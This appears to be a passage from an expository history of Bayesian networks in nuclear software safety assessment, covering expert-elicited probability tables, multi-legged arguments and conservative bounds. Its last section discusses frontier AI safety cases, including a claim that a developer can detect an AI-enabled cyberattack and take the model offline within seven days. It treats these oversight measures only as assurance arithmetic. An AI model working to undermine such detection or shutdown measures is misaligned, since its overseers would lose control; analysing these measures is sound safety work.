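Littlewood and colleagues also wrote the network's calculations as algebra, which let them see how much each cluster contributed. In one case, the requirements and process evidence gave a 65% chance of an unsatisfactory design process, and the favourable checks on the specification reduced this to 28%. The algebra also let them find some overconfidence. In the same case, two superficial reports and two average ones gave a 100% probability that the requirements were poor, because the assessor had put zeros in several tables. Replacing the zeros with small probabilities would have avoided this.

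### Three questions about validation

Fenton and colleagues distinguished three questions about whether a network is valid. The easiest to answer is whether it is consistent. The Hugin software that did the calculations could detect loops of arrows and rescale columns of probabilities that did not add up to 1. They pointed out that automatic rescaling might hide a mistake the assessor would want to correct.

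Checking whether the network matches the expert's beliefs is harder, partly because the expert may never have held such detailed beliefs before someone asked for them. Littlewood and colleagues suspected that the expert would have found a range of values equally acceptable for most of the numbers, so they wanted to know which conclusions held across the whole range. They also found some definitions unclear, and asked what it would mean for the requirements for a simple problem to be of higher quality than those for a complex one.

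They also worried about "tunnel vision". Experts might leave a kind of evidence out of the diagram because it is rarely available, and then overlook it when it is available and important.

Their main remedy was to keep showing the expert what the tables implied, as they had with the plot with the spike. They also suggested a fallback for experts who hold only rough beliefs, such as that more of one thing makes another more likely. An analyst might be able to fill in the missing detail in a way that provably never errs towards optimism. This seems a better aim than extracting hundreds of exact numbers, but they did not try it on the nuclear network.

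Littlewood and colleagues said that checking whether the expert's beliefs are true of the world was beyond the scope of their work. Medical researchers can often test a network against large databases, but nuclear assessors have few cases. The choice of goal made testing even harder, because nobody directly observes whether a specification was "OK" or "good". Someone would first have to extend the network to include something observable, such as failures in service.

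The authors reported that building the network helped the expert question and analyse the criteria behind the judgements. This is plausible, but it rests on one assessor, who was probably also an author.

### SERENE and reusable fragments

SERENE, which overlapped with DeVa, tried to make networks easier to build. The Centre for Software Reliability lists City's partners as ERA Technology in Britain, TÜV Nord in Germany, Électricité de France (EDF) and Objectif Technologie in France, and Hugin Expert in Denmark.

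The project's main product was a 200-page guide, SERENE Partners' *The SERENE Method Manual* (1999). Its authors had noticed that safety networks kept using the same few patterns, which they called idioms. They identified five:

- Definition or synthesis: several variables define or combine into another, as the frequency and severity of failures define safety.
- Process and product: inputs to a piece of work affect what comes out of it.
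- Measurement: an observed value depends on the true value and on the accuracy of the measurement.
- Induction: past cases inform a judgement about a new one, with an allowance for how similar they are.
- Reconciliation: two separate estimates of the same quantity have to agree.

The manual's main example of measurement is testing. The number of faults that testers find depends on how many there are and how accurate the tests are. In one version, the authors gave these chances of finding few faults:

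| Accuracy of testing | Solution of low correctness | Medium correctness | High correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

If an assessor starts with equal belief in the three levels of correctness, and highly accurate testing finds few faults, the chance of high correctness rises from 33% to 0.7/(0.1 + 0.25 + 0.7), or about 67%. If the testing is inaccurate, the chance falls slightly, to 31%. It should hardly change in that case, and the small fall comes from the 0.3 in the top row, which looks like another slip. The pattern is still more informative than a fault count alone, because careless testers also find few faults.

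SERENE Partners also let users replace tables with formulas. If a program has n faults and testers have a probability p of finding each one, the number found follows a binomial distribution, so users don't have to fill in a cell for every possible count. Formulas suit fault counts better than variables such as the performance of a design process, which has no accepted formula.

The synthesis idiom helped somewhat with large probability tables. A variable with five values and three parents, each also with five values, needs a table of 5⁴ = 625 entries. If a fixed rule first combines the parents into one summary with five values, the table shrinks to 5² = 25. The summary is essentially the extra variable that DeVa's assessor had declined. This method works only if the parents affect the outcome only through the summary, and an expert may have good reasons to doubt that.

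Users could then join fragments that shared a variable. Typically, one fragment predicts the number of faults from the design work, and another uses that number to predict what testing will find. The second fragment has only a prior for the number of faults, so the joined network discards that prior and keeps the first fragment's table. If the shared variable had parents in both fragments, someone would have to write a new table covering all the parents. The manual works through a full example for a regulator, joining four fragments into a network of nine variables.

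The industrial partners built much larger networks. EDF's had more than a hundred variables and covered part of a nuclear plant's instrumentation and control, even though it left out random hardware failures and human factors. Bouissou, Martin and Ourghanlian (1999) argued in *Assessment of a safety-critical system including software* that the assessment can only be qualitative because design faults are so hard to predict. SERENE Partners, by contrast, listed the ability to quantify safety among the method's benefits, but conceded that many of the beliefs behind safety standards had not yet been confirmed empirically.

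Idioms make a network quicker to build and easier to read, but they do not show that its probabilities are right. According to CORDIS, the SERENE project planned practical trials and a quantified comparison with conventional methods, which might have provided some evidence. CORDIS's *Safety and risk evaluation using Bayesian nets*, written shortly before the project ended in June 1999, describes the method and tool as still "under test and validation". Much of the method later went into AgenaRisk, a software tool for Bayesian networks, according to Queen Mary University of London's *SERENE Project*.

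## How much confidence extra evidence adds

SERENE made networks quicker to build, but an assessor also needs to know how much confidence further evidence adds. In *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment*, an early study partly funded by DATUM, Littlewood and Wright (1995) worked out how far a good record with earlier products should raise confidence in a new one.

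### Experience with similar products

In Littlewood and Wright's model, each product has its own pfd, drawn from one distribution for the whole family of products. They counted two products as similar if an assessor who had seen neither run would have no view on which was more reliable. The products may still turn out to differ a good deal.

Nobody knows the family's distribution, so the assessor needs a prior for that too. Littlewood and Wright used beta distributions, whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b, and mostly treated every pair of values within some range as equally likely. Let m be the chance that a product survives n demands when a and b are known. If three earlier products have each survived n demands, the chance that a fourth will do the same is

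E(m⁴) / E(m³)

where E is the average over the assessor's prior for a and b. The earlier records matter only because they change beliefs about those two numbers.

In the example, each of three earlier products had met 10 million demands without failing. One of the priors gave these results:

| Evidence | Chance that the new product survives its next 10 million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Three earlier products, 10 million clean demands each | 75% |
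| The new product's own 10 million clean demands | 96% |
| Both | 99% |

The 75% figure hardly changed across eight different ranges for a and b. Littlewood and Wright conjectured that, for k − 1 perfect predecessors and very long records, the figure tends to (k − 1)/k. If so, an assessor would need 99 perfect predecessors to reach 99%, and no maker of reactor protection systems has that many. Once the new product had its own record, however, evidence from the earlier products cut the remaining chance of failure from 4% to 1%, which is useful because that evidence costs almost nothing.

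The chance of survival was much higher only when the prior already made it so. When the prior capped the family's average pfd at 1 in 10 million, the chance was 99.97% before any evidence and still 99.97% after three perfect records. Anyone who places great trust in a new system because of past successes therefore has to defend a prior that already includes most of that trust.

Which prior gave the better result also depended on the measure used. After the new product's own clean record, one prior gave an average pfd of about 4 in 100 and a 96% chance of surviving the next 10 million demands. Another gave an average pfd more than eighty times lower, but only a 94% chance of survival. This can happen because a small chance that the product is very unreliable can account for most of the average pfd while barely affecting the chance of survival.

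### A second line of argument

An assessor can also support the same claim with two argument legs, each a line of assumptions, evidence and reasoning. A British defence standard, for example, suggested basing one leg on logical proof and another on statistical testing.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, explained why more of the same evidence may not be enough. Suppose a clean test leaves 1% doubt about a claim if its assumptions hold, and the assessor is 99% sure that they do. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions fail, the total doubt is

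0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0199

More tests can shrink the first term but not the second. A leg with different assumptions might reduce both. If two legs were independent, the combined doubt would be the product of the doubts about each, as in Dempster's rule. But Bloomfield and Littlewood thought real legs would seldom be independent.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a network to find out what happens when they are not. It had six variables:

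- Z: whether the system's specification is correct.
- O: whether the test oracle, the means of judging test outputs, is correct.
- S: the system's pfd.
- V: whether verification shows that the system meets its specification.
- T: whether the system gets through n tests without a reported failure.
- C: whether the assessor accepts the claim, here that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000.

Arrows run from Z to S and O, because a mistake in the specification can lead to both a bad system and a bad oracle. The tests could then miss the failures that the mistake causes. V depends on S and Z, T depends on S and O, and C depends on V and T.

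With a correct oracle, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the chance of failing any one test. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assumed that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification. They then derived a formula for the doubt that remains after both legs succeed. Its twelve parameters represent an expert's beliefs, so they could vary those beliefs and see how the doubt changed.

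In a case they considered reasonably plausible, each leg alone left 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. That is a little over a third of the doubt from one leg, but three times the 1.4% that independent legs would give.

The case is less typical than it looks. Littlewood and Wright described the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle as positively associated, but the probabilities they printed make the association negative. The oracle has a 38% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and a 71% chance if it is wrong. They had expected the opposite. Their formula gives the following doubts when only this association changes:

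| Association between a correct specification and a correct oracle | Testing alone | Verification alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, as printed | 12.4% | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| None | 12.6% | 12.0% | 6.9% |
| Positive, of the same size | 12.9% | 12.0% | 9.1% |

With a positive association, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt left by the better leg alone. In another example with a positive association, the gain is smaller still. Verification alone leaves 12% doubt, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%.

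### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also searched for sets of beliefs under which successful evidence makes an expert less confident. The easiest example to understand involves testing alone. The expert is almost sure that the specification is correct, and expects a pfd of about 4 in 10,000 if it is. At that rate, 17,921 tests should produce about seven failures, but the oracle reports none.

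The system may be better than expected, or the oracle may be missing failures. The chance that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. This expert believes that a faulty oracle usually goes with a faulty specification, and a faulty specification with a very unreliable system, so confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 falls from 99.6% to 67%.

A stranger case involves two legs that each raise confidence when used alone:

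| | No verification | Successful verification |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without failure | 99.96% | 96.7% |

Adding verification to the tests makes the doubt nearly ninety times larger. The expert is initially 99.97% sure that the specification is correct, but thinks that if it is wrong, the oracle is 96% likely to be wrong. If the specification is correct, the system has only a 0.97% chance of being perfect. Verification wrongly rejects a perfect system 12.4% of the time and passes an imperfect one about 5 times in a million. An imperfect system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is probably near 0 if the specification is correct and near 1 if the specification is wrong.

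With a correct specification, the chance of passing verification is therefore about

0.0097 × (1 − 0.124) ≈ 0.0085

If the specification is wrong, verification is assumed to pass with probability 1. A pass multiplies the odds that the specification is wrong by nearly 120. Without tests, a pass still raises confidence overall, because it also rules out the large chance that a bad system was built to a correct specification. When tests have already ruled that out, verification mainly adds suspicion that the specification is wrong. The tests cannot remove this suspicion, because if the specification is wrong, the oracle used to judge the test results is probably wrong too.

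Littlewood and Wright's own explanation gives more weight to the tests, which also weaken trust in the oracle and the specification. But by their figures, the tests raise doubt about the specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%, and verification then raises it to 3.7%.

They took no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs, and suspected that some of the numbers were unrealistic. They also wondered how much of the result was due to their pessimistic assumptions. In this case, probably most of it was. If only 1% of systems passed verification against a wrong specification, a pass would hardly change the odds. An assumption meant to prevent overconfidence had made good evidence look bad, and they noticed only because they had worked through the algebra. They warned that people who just fill in tables and run the software could easily miss such effects.

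### A dispute over cheaper assessments

Littlewood had already objected publicly to careless use of Bayesian networks. *Search for the unnecessary*, published in Nuclear Engineering International in October 2001, had presented these networks as a way to find safety requirements that cost more than they are worth. Littlewood and Wright attribute the article to S. Yih and C.-F. Fan.

Yih and Fan's main example was independent verification and validation, in which a team separate from the developers checks the software. They wrote that at Sizewell B this had added 60% to the overall cost without finding any important defects. They built a network of influences on quality, turned it into a tree of possible outcomes and counted the branches that ended with many or few defects. Because they had no data on how often each branch occurs, they treated the remaining branches as equally likely. They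 concluded that the extra checks were not justified for a good product with a capable internal team, but greatly improved a poor product. They acknowledged that the method needed more work, including on uncertainty and sensitivity.

Courtois, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Strigini replied in January 2002 in *Search for the Unnecessary*. They argued that independent checking exists mainly to provide justified confidence, so a check that finds no faults is not wasted. They called the claim that networks could greatly reduce the work behind a safety case "unfounded and dangerous".

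Courtois and colleagues also objected to the way Yih and Fan filled in the network. They argued that expert opinions on such poorly understood matters need expensive scrutiny before anyone can trust them, and that Bayes' theorem cannot produce well-founded conclusions from unfounded beliefs. Two of the variables had seven parents each. Even if every parent had only two values, an expert would have to supply probabilities for 128 combinations, and DeVa's assessor had needed several shortcuts for a table with five parents. Treating unknown frequencies as equal did not solve the problem, because statisticians have no agreed way to represent ignorance. Courtois and colleagues added that nobody had worked out how to validate such networks, and that some variables in the example had no arrows to or from any others.

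Their criticism of the equal frequencies seems the most damaging. A count of branches depends on how the analyst happens to divide up the possibilities, so it gives little information about how often defects occur. But all four had long worked with Bayesian methods, and they still considered networks "a helpful formalism".

### Fuller networks or fewer stated beliefs

Fenton and Neil were more hopeful about how widely people could use networks. *Combining evidence in risk analysis using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton and Neil, 2004) gives the example of a buyer who must accept or reject a component for a critical system, even if there are few test results, and justify the decision afterwards. Fenton and Neil thought a network was probably the best way to do this, because it combines judgement with data and leaves reasoning that others can inspect.

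Their network starts with a 48% chance that a component causes no safety-related failures in ten years. For a component with a very good supplier, moderately complex requirements and heavy use, the chance rises to 70%. If the best possible testing then finds no faults, the chance passes the buyer's target of 95%. If the buyer learns that the testing was very poor, it drops back to about 70%.

As in SERENE, Fenton and Neil handled large probability tables with templates and simple formulas, such as a weighted average of the parent nodes. AgenaRisk included these features, along with a questionnaire that hides the network from end users. They concluded that such assessments were no longer an "expensive time-consuming luxury". These tools remove much of the labour, but a weighted average is also an assumption about how the parent nodes combine, and someone still has to show that it is right.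 Fenton and Neil reported that companies such as Philips and QinetiQ had used the methods successfully, but gave no comparison of predictions with later failures.

Hunte, Neil and Fenton (2020) later applied the approach to consumer goods in *Product risk assessment*. They wanted to improve on RAPEX, the method that British and EU regulators mainly used to judge the risk from products such as toys and kettles. When test data are scarce, their network can use expert judgement and information about similar products and the manufacturer's processes and reputation. It also allows for the quality of the tests. In one example, a hazard appears once in 2,000 trials. The estimated chance of the hazard is about 1 in 1,000 per use if the trials resembled normal use, but about 1 in 50 if the testing was poor.

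Littlewood meanwhile looked for conclusions that needed fewer stated beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, a group that included him, asked an expert for only one: a probability of 1 − x that the pfd is no higher than y. The worst case that fits this belief is a pfd of exactly y with probability 1 − x, and a system that always fails with probability x. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

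y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

The group wanted to test reasoning they had met in the Sizewell B assessment. People there had seemed to argue that reasonable confidence in a pfd below 1 in 10,000 allowed them to treat a pfd below 1 in 1,000 as certain. By this formula, they would have needed 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim.

A short period of operation without failure adds a lot of confidence. An expert who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 5 in 10,000 starts with a bound of about 105 in 10,000. After 50 demands without failure, the bound falls to 5.73 in 10,000, because a system that always fails would have failed on the first demand. But the bound can never fall below the expert's figure of 5 in 10,000, however long the system runs without failing.

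It can fall further if the expert also assigns some probability to the system being perfect. In 2002, Littlewood and his co-signatories called claims of complete perfection unbelievable for systems as complex as those of the time. Assigning a probability to perfection is a weaker claim than asserting it, and Bishop and colleagues thought an expert might support it with evidence of a very simple design and formal verification.

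This approach is easier to defend than a large network because a critic has only one or two beliefs to question. But process evidence affects the result only through those beliefs, so the expert still has to weigh it privately. The bound also assumes a perfect oracle and realistic demands, and doubt about the oracle can matter a lot, as it did in the two-leg model.

### Combining claims in a whole safety case

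A complete safety case combines many claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a case for one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. It claimed that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven components. If all seven must hold and are independent, 95% confidence overall requires

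p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

for each one. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve. They also criticised the calculation, since the same staff and budget might lie behind several components. Under this rule, every extra claim lowers the total, so a more thorough case can look weaker. They suggested Bayesian networks as one way to represent the dependencies.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, replied that the right calculation depends on how the claims are related. Detecting the attack, revising the safety case and removing the model must all succeed in turn, so multiplying their confidences is correct, and the example values of 48%, 81% and 56% give 22%. When two diverse legs support the same claim, the doubts multiply instead. If testing gives 95% confidence and code analysis gives 90%, the combined doubt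 is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. This assumes the legs are independent, and an assessor who cannot justify that can keep the 95% from the better leg.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the result by the assessor's confidence that the legs are diverse. If that confidence is 90%, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from either leg alone. This seems too harsh, because the 95% from testing does not disappear if the two legs overlap.

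For more complicated dependencies, they recommend a network. Their example adapts the testing half of the 2007 model and adds a variable for how easily the specification can be tested, which affects the oracle. They report that an incorrect system has a 33% chance of passing its tests, or 13% if the specification is known to be highly testable.

Their printed table cannot produce the 33%. It gives an incorrect system a 5% chance of passing with a correct oracle and 30% with a bad one, so no mixture of the two can exceed 30%. Both reported results fit if the network used 0.857 instead of 0.30. That is 0.30/0.35, so someone probably entered 0.30 and 0.05 in a column that should have added up to 1, and the Hugin software rescaled them. With the printed value, the two results would be about 14% and 8%. Bloomfield and Rushby said they had invented the numbers and cared more about the relationships,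 and a testable specification still helps. But DeVa's researchers had feared that automatic rescaling would hide this kind of mistake.
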